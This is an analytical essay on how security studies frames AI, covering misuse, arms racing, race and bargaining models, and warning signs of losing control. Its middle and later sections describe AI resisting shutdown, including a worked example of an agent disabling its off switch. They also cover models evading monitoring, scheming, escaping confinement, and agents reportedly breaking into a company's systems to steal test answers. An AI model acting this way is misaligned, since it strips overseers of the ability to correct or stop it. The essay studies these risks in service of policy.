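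In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations calls AGI a "non-kinetic tool", meaning that it does not do physical damage directly, as a bomb does. She groups it with the internet, radio and automation. She argues that it needs a connection to hardware or infrastructure, such as a fighter jet or a pipeline, to have a military effect. She expects its most acute effects to come through information, for example if a deepfake misled an American president's advisers.

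Dumbacher's category describes how a technology does harm but leaves open whether a person chose the harm. As she notes, attackers have already reached American pipelines and water plants through computer networks, so an AI agent might be able to reach them without anyone connecting it. She also says that military testers will have to deal with advanced models that scheme or hide their abilities, a problem radio operators never had.

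Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on how fast people deploy AI, and armed forces may be less cautious than hospitals. Their essay explicitly leaves out military AI because much of it is secret and its dynamics are unusual, which is a large omission when applying the argument to security studies. In January 2026, the month before the attack on Iran, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy. The military did not require proof that such systems make strikes safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

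Maven's history partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, so it took nine years to reach the scale of its use in the Iran war. But Anthropic released Claude in 2023, and Claude was part of Maven less than three years later. Once an organization has built a system like Maven, it can add a new model fairly quickly.

A dangerous AI might also cause harm before it spread through the economy, because the company that built it would be using it first. Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted part of this point. In November 2025 they published a joint statement of common ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast and people may lose control of it. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until AGI in a strong sense arrived, that such AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon, and that nobody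 had yet solved how to align AI with human intentions.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that does not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. It still concludes that the United States and the West must keep control of AI's direction, which shows that a critic can reject the idea that AI is normal technology and remain state-centric.

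Defenders can answer that bottlenecks would also slow an AI that no one controlled, since people could notice each time it tried to get computing power, money or human help. This is plausible if companies and governments actually limit permissions and monitor their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor advise them to do so, but competitors in a hurry may not follow this advice.

### Adoption before AGI

By 2025 Horowitz thought American officials were paying too much attention to AGI. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025) criticize the idea of a winner-take-all race to AGI. They argue that the race has no clear finish line because researchers cannot agree on what AGI is. Yet in 2024 a bipartisan commission that advises Congress on China had called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

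Horowitz and Kahn doubt that any country could keep the benefits to itself. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but companies around the world made fortunes from cars. Ford dominated the early market because of its production methods, not its engines. They say China is concentrating on use, and its AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread adoption in particular industries by 2027. If the United States pursues AGI instead, it could produce the most advanced models and still fall behind countries that make better use of AI.

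They want the US government to modernize its computers and data, help pilot projects become working systems, and train its employees. The training would cover automation bias, the tendency to overestimate how accurate an automated system is. If the reports about Central Command are correct, automation bias contributed to the Minab strike, so this training would address a danger that has already killed people. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, welcomed the absence of the term "AGI" from the White House's AI Action Plan and called for evidence-based strategies for adoption.

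Part of the argument is out of date. Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the best models still reasoned shallowly and generalized poorly, and they treated OpenAI's GPT-5 as a normal advance. AI has since become much better at long and difficult reasoning, so the prospect of AGI is harder to dismiss as a delusion. Their advice about adoption holds up better, because an agency with old computers and disorganized data will struggle to use even an excellent model.

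Horowitz and Kahn mainly argue against a race for national advantage, however, and a government could refuse to race while still preparing for AI that escapes control. It could test models for dangerous behavior before adopting them, which would also make adoption safer. Horowitz and Kahn don't want officials to stop thinking about AGI, and they say some of the best policies for today's AI, such as funding research and power infrastructure, would also bring more advanced systems sooner. If so, the goals of adopting today's AI and developing more advanced systems compete less than the article's title suggests.

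In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue for planning ahead because national security leaders rarely get to choose their problems. George W. Bush, for example, planned to reduce American commitments abroad, but the September 11 attacks reversed that. By this reasoning, officials should prepare for an AI crisis even if they would rather work on procurement.

Defenders might answer that officials have limited time and that businesses have an interest in how officials spend it. Lindsay argues that dreams of an AGI paradise and fears of an apocalypse help sell AI, and that the safety rules some large companies support would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. These incentives are a reason to examine the warnings carefully, but they don't show that the warnings are false.

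Lindsay also rejects the prospect of AGI, putting its chance of appearing in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He relies on the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay argues that AI has nothing at stake in a war, so people still have to supply the goals and values behind military decisions. But a system could competently pursue an unwanted outcome without caring about anything, so this argument does not rule out AI as an independent source of danger.

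### Limits on very capable AI

Someone who expects AGI soon can still defend the framing with an argument from James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He compares much of the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they play. If AI could do anything physics allows, no defense would work, and the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere. Fearon thinks it is more useful to ask what even a superintelligent AI could not do.

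He begins with nuclear weapons, which made it possible for a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a weak state can deter a strong one. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. This security depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to strike back after an attack. If AGI made a country much richer or gave it better drones, its nuclear-armed rivals would still have that protection. To remove it, the country would have to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one attack or block almost every weapon the rival launched in return.

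Fearon doubts that AGI could make either possible. One obstacle is randomness. A general can choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and an AI without detailed information about the toss cannot predict the result, however intelligent it is. Missiles that change course unpredictably create a similar problem for defenses.

Complexity is another obstacle. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test under real conditions. Suppose an attack had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working. The chance that all of them would work is about 37 percent (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Backup systems could improve the odds, but the attacker could not be confident of the estimate. The defender could also use decoys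 to make the task harder. Fearon cites Edward Geist of the research organization RAND, who argues that combining the necessary sensor data may be too hard even for quantum computers.

States would also respond to a growing threat. They could, for example, further isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, or put missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, they might smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory.

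Fearon adds that organizations limit what a state can do with good ideas. If an AGI devised a brilliant way to use drone swarms, people would still have to build the factories, train the forces and make thousands of small decisions, often with conflicting preferences and incomplete information. Some obstacles to collective choice are mathematical, so greater intelligence could not remove them. Arrow's theorem, for instance, shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can always satisfy a few modest conditions.

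Fearon concludes that the fear of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify an all-out race or an attack on the rival's AI projects. He worries more that individuals and small groups will use AI to make biological weapons or spread distrust. His argument therefore supports the tool framing more than state-centrism, since the users who concern him most are often not states. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, emphasizes that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought a rival was about to gain an overwhelming advantage might still attack, but state-based theories are well suited to explain that danger.

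The limits Fearon describes mostly concern nuclear war between states, and he takes no position on AI that acts independently. The threat of a second strike deters attackers who have cities to lose, but an AI system outside human control would have none, and the computers running it might be in the country it threatened. It could disable power grids or deceive officials while the nuclear forces remained intact, so it would not need to find every submarine. Fearon admits he isn't sure what anyone could do about an AI able to brainwash or extort the people who run a nuclear command system.

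Some of the limits Fearon describes would still apply to such an AI. If it tried to seize lasting power, it would have to carry out a long plan that it could not fully test, against people whose responses it could not fully predict, and it would depend on factories and power stations that people run. But an AI agent that had copied itself to other computers might be able to fail many times and try again, whereas a disarming nuclear strike has to succeed almost completely the first time, because one surviving submarine can destroy several cities. His argument is therefore a better reason to doubt a sudden takeover than to doubt a gradual loss of control, in which people fail to correct a series of smaller problems.

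## The case that the framing leaves out a danger

Critics of the framing can accept nearly everything its defenders say about misuse, arms racing and war. Their complaint is that an analyst who looks only for hostile people and governments will overlook an AI system that does harm nobody intended. Different authors supply different parts of the argument, which together come to five steps:

1. To assess a threat, analysts ask who has both the capability and the intent to do harm.
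2. Under the framing, only people and states can have intent.
3. An AI system therefore counts as part of someone's capability and never as a source of threat.
4. Misuse, racing and war fill the resulting lists of dangers.
5. If AI systems can pursue goals that nobody gave them, those lists are incomplete.

### Capability and intent

Analysts have paired capability with intent since at least the 1950s. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the pairing to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, who wrote it as a formula:

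Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the formula multiplies the two estimates, the perceived threat disappears if either is zero. Singer, writing about disarmament, wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into United Nations custody. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

The multiplication also shows how the omission happens. An analyst who assumes that software cannot have intent enters zero for intent, so the product is zero however capable the software becomes. The software's capability counts only once the analyst assigns it to a government or a group. Few people calculate with the formula, but it still guides defense work. *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report on AI and global security from the Federation of American Scientists, gives nearly the same formula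 and adds that some analysts expect this human-centered approach to fit less well as AI systems gain autonomy.

Some official definitions make the same assumption. *Appendix E Glossary*, which reproduces terms from the US Department of Homeland Security, defines an adversary as an "individual, group, organization, or government". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) found that most American rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or to "personnel". A security office that follows these rules closely would monitor a clerk who reads classified files, but might not monitor an AI agent that reads the same files. The difference already matters because the Pentagon runs AI models on classified networks and its general AI platform has more than 1.3 million users.

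The same department's definition of a threat, quoted in FEMA's *Definitions*, is wider and covers any natural or man-made "occurrence, individual, entity, or action" that could do harm. An AI system easily fits that description, so analysts who use official definitions do not always have to leave AI out.

Steps 2 and 3 are conceptual. Anyone who explains everything an AI system does by its user's aims has already ruled out aims of its own, and so must treat it as a mere capability. Steps 1 and 4 are empirical claims about how analysts work and what they write, which anyone can check against published assessments. The evidence on what analysts write is mixed. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) says that people in AI policy often regard loss of control as close to science fiction, but it also cites a bipartisan Senate bill from September 2025 that might require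 the Department of Energy to evaluate the risk.

Step 5 combines a logical claim with an empirical one. If independent danger exists, a list that omits it is incomplete as a matter of logic. Most of the disagreement is about the empirical question of whether AI systems can pursue goals nobody gave them. An omission does no harm if the missing danger is trivial or very remote, so critics have to show that this danger is both possible and serious.

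### How advanced AI differs from earlier weapons

Engineers who design a missile specify how it should steer. If it goes off course, they can look for the part or line of code that departed from the design. Developers of a modern AI system specify a training process instead. They give the system a huge number of examples and tasks, and the process adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the results. Nobody writes down the resulting behavior, and even the developers have trouble working it out from the numbers.

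Suppose a company trains an agent to defend a computer network, and every stranger who logs in during training is an attacker. An agent that learned to keep out strangers would score as well as one that learned to keep out attackers. The company might discover that its agent had learned the wrong goal only when the agent blocked an unfamiliar engineer sent to change its settings. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list it among seven possible warning signs of a loss of control.

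AI agents can also act for much longer than most weapons. A homing torpedo pursues its target without help, but only for minutes, and it decides little except where to steer. People can give an AI agent a broad goal and let it choose the steps, on tasks that would take a person days or weeks. While it works, it may meet situations its developers never considered, and it has more chances to collect passwords, money or other resources it could use for purposes they did not intend.

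For many critics, the most important difference is that an AI system might have a reason to resist shutdown. Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. He also argued that systems with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help achieve nearly any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an everyday example in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from using its off switch, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

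Whether this reason is strong enough to act on depends on how likely an agent is to be stopped for disabling its off switch. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing a task, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it has a 90 percent chance of finishing. If it disables the switch, people may catch it and stop it some other way. If the chance of that is 4 percent, disabling the switch raises its chance of finishing to 96 percent. If the chance is 15 percent, disabling the switch lowers its chance of finishing to 85 percent, so it does better to leave the switch alone. Good monitoring can therefore deter such an agent, but only as long as the agent cannot evade it, which is why critics expect the problem to grow as AI systems become more capable.

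Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, put the argument to a foreign-policy audience in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. He reasons that an autonomous agent with almost any long-term goal has the best chance of achieving it if it preserves itself. He imagines a superintelligent system copying itself across the internet, winning people over or threatening them, and finally eliminating humanity once robots could do the work it needed. That last step is much more speculative than the incentive for self-preservation. Bengio also notes that a person could deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself. That would begin as misuse, but the person's aims might explain less and less of what the system did afterward.

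The argument does not depend on AI that surpasses people at everything. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions of loss of control and finds that some assume superintelligence, while Russell's refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine".

However, an agent with an incentive to resist shutdown won't necessarily do so. It has less reason to resist if its task is short, or if it cares more about following instructions than about finishing. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they would treat an attempt to switch them off as useful information. Today's AI systems may also be too inconsistent to pursue any one goal as single-mindedly as the coffee robot. Models have resisted shutdown in some controlled tests, but critics object that the prompts or the artificial settings may have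 encouraged it. At least one serious incident has happened outside such a setting. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents that were supposed to have no internet access broke into a real company's systems to steal the answers to their test.

### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND included this danger in their February 2025 list of five national security problems that AGI would create. Mitre presented the list to a Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model able to do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

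Four of the problems fit the framing at least partly. In one, which Mitre calls "wonder weapons", a state uses AI as a tool to gain a sudden and decisive military advantage. His example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back with one of its own.

Another problem is a "systemic shift" in national power as militaries adopt AGI widely. The shift might favor, for instance, forces that hide over forces that search for them, or large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. Mitre relies here on Horowitz's work on adoption.

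AGI might also teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, such as malicious software. Mitre calls such a system a "malicious mentor", although the malicious intent would be the user's. This problem still fits the tool framing, but it is less state-centric because the users need not work for any government.

Instability, the last of the four, comes from the race. Like Mueller, Mitre worries that governments will act on mistaken beliefs about a rival's progress. The security dilemma explains such behavior well, even if AGI never arrives.

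The framing omits the remaining problem, "artificial entities". Mitre describes an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes confinement and operates across the internet as "an independent actor on the global stage". It might be misaligned and cause harm unintentionally. In the extreme case, its objectives would give it a reason to resist being turned off. No user's aims would explain its actions, and it would not be serving any state.

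Mitre gave no probability for any of the five, and the testimony contains little evidence about artificial entities in particular. It does show that a conventional defense research organization can list the danger without abandoning the rest of its analysis. Most of his advice still suited a tool. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre recommended that the government learn what the technology can do, look for military applications and prepare for contingencies, and only the last of these covered loss of control.

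Several security institutions had adopted the distinction by 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Goldstein, Dumbacher's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, divides the crisis into AI that helps malicious people build weapons and AI models that deceive their makers and try to escape control. He expects little from Washington and wants the leading AI companies to organize the response, so he too departs from state-centrism. In a report paid for by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, the Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether a proposal treats people, people working with AI, or AI systems as the relevant actor. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) connect the danger to rivalry between states in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, arguing that people can keep meaningful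 agency alongside AI only if competing powers are stable enough to let them arrange it.

### Is "intent" the wrong word?

Talk of intent can mislead when applied to software. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses alignment researchers of speculatively ascribing autonomy to AI models, at the expense of established methods for making systems safe. Lindsay's point that computers don't care about anything leads to a similar objection. If threat assessment depends on intent and a machine has none, perhaps the machine belongs in some other kind of analysis.

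Critics of the framing can answer that security analysts already recognize some threats that don't require intent. The US government's definition of an insider threat covers harm that someone does "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes careless employees as well as spies. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that an AI model with authorized access and the ability to do damage meets the same conditions, whether or not it has a mind. Singer's formula also refers to *estimated* intent, which in practice is a prediction about what an adversary will do. Analysts could make the same kind of prediction about an AI system from its observed tendencies.

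This answers the objection to the word, but analysts would still have to make the prediction, and contrived laboratory tests may be a poor basis for it. Pistillo and colleagues also overstate the resemblance when they call AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from human staff. Thousands of copies of one model could share the same flaw, and a background check on debts and foreign contacts would reveal nothing about any of them. Their recommendations are more careful. They want agencies to test each model under conditions like those of its actual job, monitor it continuously and limit the damage it could do if it got past the tests and monitoring.

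### Is it just another kind of accident?

Accident investigators already study harm that nobody wanted, so a separate category might be unnecessary. Militaries have long experience with automation that goes wrong. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were supervising it both times, but according to CNAS (2026), the automation was part of the reason they didn't understand what the system was doing. *Safety Co-Option* adds that safety engineers try to prevent hazardous effects whatever their cause, including the system's own intent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who warn about loss of control, also present it as an established engineering problem, comparable to accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices.

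The critics' best answer is that an AI system, unlike an ordinary fault, may look for a way around the safeguards. If a plant has two independent safety barriers that each fail once in a thousand times, both should fail together about once in a million times (0.001 × 0.001). That estimate no longer holds if an AI system can search for the circumstances in which both fail, because the failures are then not independent. Security specialists know this problem from burglars and hackers, who choose the moment when the guard is away and the alarm is off. Their experience is a reason to treat such a system as a threat and not only as a hazard.

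After the second Patriot shootdown, the military effectively took the system offline. That worked because a Patriot battery does nothing to stay in service, but an AI system with a reason to avoid shutdown might make the same response much harder. The Federation of American Scientists finds a related gap in the two main theories of accidents, which both assume that people remain the final authority over the system. Normal accident theory holds that complex, tightly connected systems will inevitably fail now and then, while high-reliability theory holds that disciplined organizations can run them safely.

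Accident analysis still covers part of the danger. Stix and colleagues think ordinary malfunctions could cause a loss of control even if researchers solved alignment completely. Analysts who add AI systems to their lists of threats will therefore still need accident analysis.

### The cost of adding speculative threats

Officials who exaggerate a threat can do great damage. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. Stigler (2016), a professor at the US Naval War College, questions the seriousness of the threat that led Kennedy to take this risk, since Moscow was trying to impose only "some small measure of vulnerability" on the United States. Exaggerated fears of runaway AI could similarly push a government to attack a rival's data centers. Officials would also learn to ignore real alarms after repeated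 false ones, and Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions of loss of control make false alarms more likely.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reply that even a 5 percent chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a security priority. That figure is an illustration, not an estimate, and the same reasoning would make many other imaginable catastrophes priorities too. What officials should do also depends on what precautions cost and whether they work.

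Some precautions require few resources. Stix and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, recommend limiting an AI system's permissions, which also reduces the damage from hackers and ordinary malfunctions. The scale of severity and persistence that Stix and colleagues propose could keep officials from treating every misbehaving agent as the start of a catastrophe. Contingency plans also take little to prepare, and Chorev and Predd also cite the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as crises that overturned a president's priorities.

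Leaving the danger out also distorts decisions about the other dangers. In a talk summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that reducing one of his five problems can make another worse. A government that fears a rival's wonder weapon may decide to build AGI first, and its developers will then have less time to find out what their systems have learned to pursue. Bengio expects such a race to raise the risk of AI that escapes human control. An official whose list contained only misuse, racing and war could weigh the military advantage of going faster against the chance of provoking an attack, but would see no harm in the lost testing time.

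## Extending state-based theory to AI that no one controls

Scholars can accept that AI might escape human control and still use the methods of security studies to explain what happens next. Some keep states as the only actors but allow that the AI those states build might not obey them. Others treat the AI itself as a possible party to conflict and ask when it and humanity would fight.

### Racing and safety

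Richard Danzig, who was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, made an early argument of this kind in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a paper for CNAS. American strategy had long relied on better technology to keep the country safe. Danzig argued that technological superiority is not the same as security, because militaries were coming to depend on technologies, including AI and synthetic biology, that are complex, new and hard to understand. He expected accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage, and he doubted that keeping a person involved in each decision would prevent them.

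Some of these accidents would cross borders, as an escaped pathogen would, so Americans would have to worry about the mistakes of Russian and Chinese engineers as well as their own. Deterrence would not help much, since the threat of retaliation does not prevent accidents. Danzig wanted Washington to work with its rivals on reporting accidents and planning for them. His solution is as state-centric as Walt's work, but he dropped the assumption that whoever owns a technology controls it.

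In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, examined why militaries might accept such risks. He thought "arms race" was the wrong term, because AI still accounted for a small share of military spending. He worried that each military would cut short its testing for fear that a rival would deploy first. Both might end up with less reliable systems and no advantage over each other. This is a security dilemma, but unlike in Jervis's naval example, fear of the rival also makes each side's own weapons less reliable.

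An example with invented numbers shows how two states could end up in this position. They are racing to develop powerful AI systems, and each can be careful or hasty. Winning is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −20 to both. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one is hasty, it wins 90 percent of the time. A hasty winner causes a catastrophe 10 percent of the time, while a careful winner never does.

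If both states are careful, each can expect a payoff of 5, half of 10. If only one is hasty, it has an 81 percent chance of winning safely (0.9 × 0.9) and a 9 percent chance of winning and causing a catastrophe (0.9 × 0.1), so its expected payoff is 0.81 × 10 − 0.09 × 20 = 6.3. The careful state wins 10 percent of the time and faces the same 9 percent chance of catastrophe, so it can expect 0.1 × 10 − 0.09 × 20 = −0.8. If both are hasty, each has a 45 percent chance of winning safely and faces a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so each can expect 0.45 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5.

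| Payoff to a state | Its rival is careful | Its rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 5 | −0.8 |
| It is hasty | 6.3 | 2.5 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and each gets 2.5. They would each have gotten 5 if both had been careful.

An official who left the catastrophe out of the calculation would also choose to rush, but would see nothing wrong with the result. Without the catastrophe, each state gets 5 if both rush, the same as if both take care.

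Suppose the catastrophe is worth −100 instead. A state that rushes alone can now expect −0.9, so it has no reason to rush if its rival is careful. Mutual care becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone. Mutual haste is also an equilibrium, because a state with a hasty rival gets −5.5 by rushing and −8 by being careful, so the race is now a version of Rousseau's stag hunt. With these numbers, a state should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is at least about 30 percent. If the catastrophe were worth only −40, that threshold would be about 86 percent.

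Mutual haste remains an equilibrium unless the catastrophe is worse than −350. A state with a hasty rival can do little about the danger alone, since being careful lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 10 to 9 percent and removes most of the state's chance of winning. Convincing officials that AI is dangerous may therefore not be enough to stop a race. They also need some confidence that the other side will be careful too, which agreements to slow a race are meant to provide.

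Real projects can choose how careful to be, and *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models that choice. Each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The model also includes a level of enmity between teams. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

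If two teams know each other's capabilities, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity. Suppose it leads by 0.2. With enmity at 1, the limit is only 0.2, because above that the other team would cut its own safety far enough to overtake it. With enmity at 0.4, the limit rises to 0.5. The team behind could still win by being more reckless, but it would rather lose to a fairly safe rival than win with a more dangerous system.

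Armstrong and his coauthors also found that information can make a race more dangerous. In one case they model, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and disaster follows half the time. If both teams know both capabilities, disaster follows two-thirds of the time on average, because teams that discover they are in a close race cut their safety to almost nothing. Horowitz expected the opposite, that states unable to observe a rival's software would assume the worst and race harder. The predictions differ because teams in the model consider every possible rival, not only the most threatening one.

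In later models, caution is not always best. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues found that in short races, developers who ignore safety tend to win, leaving society worse off. But regulation helped only for some combinations of risk and timing, and in some long races society gained when developers took more risks.

In practice, companies do most of the racing. Days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at another company, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan argued in CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) that competition could discourage companies from investing enough in alignment, which is slow because it still depends on new discoveries. They note that leading American companies were projected to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and needed to win customers to justify the spending. Their account fits the race models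 but does not test them, because nobody knows whether a company under less pressure would have prevented the break-in.

Unlike Horowitz's and Ding's theories, race models include a variable for whether an AI system does what its builders want. But that variable is only a probability. The AI in these models makes no choices of its own, so they cannot show what would happen after it escaped.

### Bargaining with an AI

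James Fearon, who doubts that AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence, is best known for his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon set out to explain why wars happen anyway.

Suppose two sides are in a dispute over something worth 1. Side A would win a war with probability 0.6 and suffer losses of 0.1 from fighting, so it can expect 0.5 from war. Side B would win with probability 0.4 and suffer losses of 0.15, so it can expect 0.25. A will accept any share above 0.5, and B will accept any share above 0.25, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 to war. The width of this range, 0.25, equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

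Fearon argued that rational leaders could still go to war for two main reasons. They might have private information about their own strength and a reason to bluff about it, or they might find a settlement that both sides like but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein (not the Goldstein at the Council on Foreign Relations who wrote about a crisis of control) applied this model to people and AI. He thinks people who warn about AI often infer violence directly from conflicting goals, even though most conflicts never become wars. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what other parties will do, and are about as powerful as humans.

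Goldstein expects the two sides to have trouble agreeing on who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and people and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In the example above, suppose A is the AI and thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, while people put it at 0.5. The AI will accept no less than 0.7, but people will offer no more than 0.65, so no deal is acceptable to both. Any such disagreement rules out a deal if it is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

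Even if the two sides agreed about their strength, they might not be able to rely on a settlement, because AI systems are improving quickly and sometimes in jumps. Suppose everyone knows that the AI's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. After that it will accept nothing below 0.8, which leaves people at most 0.2, less than the 0.25 they can expect by fighting now. Both sides would be better off if the AI promised to leave people 0.3 and kept its promise, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep it. People might therefore start a war, even against an AI that would have preferred peace.

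Goldstein's last cause of war is a shortage of focal points, which are obvious limits on fighting that each side expects the other to respect. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities, kept the fighting within a border or treated prisoners decently, partly because each had cities, territory and soldiers of its own to protect. An AI might have none of these, so even if both sides wanted to limit a war, they might not find a limit that meant the same thing to both.

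States have commitment problems over AI too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An unconvinced rival might attack before the United States became too strong. Patell and Guest add that a government's intentions can change, because new people take office and overwhelming power might tempt those already there. Both problems shrink if the rival doubts that AI can give anyone such dominance.

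The problem of changing intentions would probably be worse with an AI. A developer can retrain or replace a model within months, so the system that made a promise might not be the one expected to keep it. The AI would also have to trust people not to alter it once it had given up its means of resisting.

Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and AI systems that analyze information similarly to humans. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, or letting them take part in democratic politics as citizens of existing countries or of a new AI state. These last proposals are riskier than measuring capabilities or limiting their growth because they would give resources to systems whose goals nobody could verify. In the bargaining model, those resources could raise the AI's chance of winning a later war.

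The model applies only to AI within a certain range of power. If an AI had a 5 percent chance of winning and a fighting cost of 0.1, it would do better to accept nothing than to fight, so people would have no reason to offer it anything. Goldstein also excludes AI that is far stronger than people because its cost of fighting would be trivial, just as people do not bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill. If AI systems moved through this range in a year or two, people would have little time to build the institutions he recommends.

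### Warning signs

One way intelligence agencies anticipate attacks is to list what an enemy would probably do beforehand, such as moving fuel and field hospitals toward a border, and then watch for it. In a February 2026 report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this method to loss of control of AI. They distinguish an indicator, a behavior that could in theory signal loss of control, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behavior has occurred.

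Their seven indicators are goal misgeneralization, scheming, manipulating people, deceiving people, acting to avoid shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, and drift, in which a system's alignment gradually gets worse while it is in use. By early 2026 they had found documented cases of all seven.

Their warning scale runs from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work. At level 1, indicators appear only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses. Signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm, and three or more indicators in one case.

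OpenAI's July incident is hard to place on this scale. The agents were in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but they stole passwords and broke into a real company, and measurable harm is a sign of level 4. The scale combines where a behavior occurs, how often, and how much damage it does, and these need not increase together. Rating each separately would avoid the problem, though officials might find one number easier to act on.

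This method requires analysts only to observe what an AI does, whereas the bargaining model requires them to decide what the AI wants and whether it is rational. Analysts may still miss some indications, because some models behave differently when they detect a test, just as an army may hide its preparations from satellites. A period without new indications is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Officials also have to understand a warning to act on it. The institute ran two tabletop exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident, which revealed a gap in people's knowledge and perception of the consequences.

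### Agents that sustain themselves

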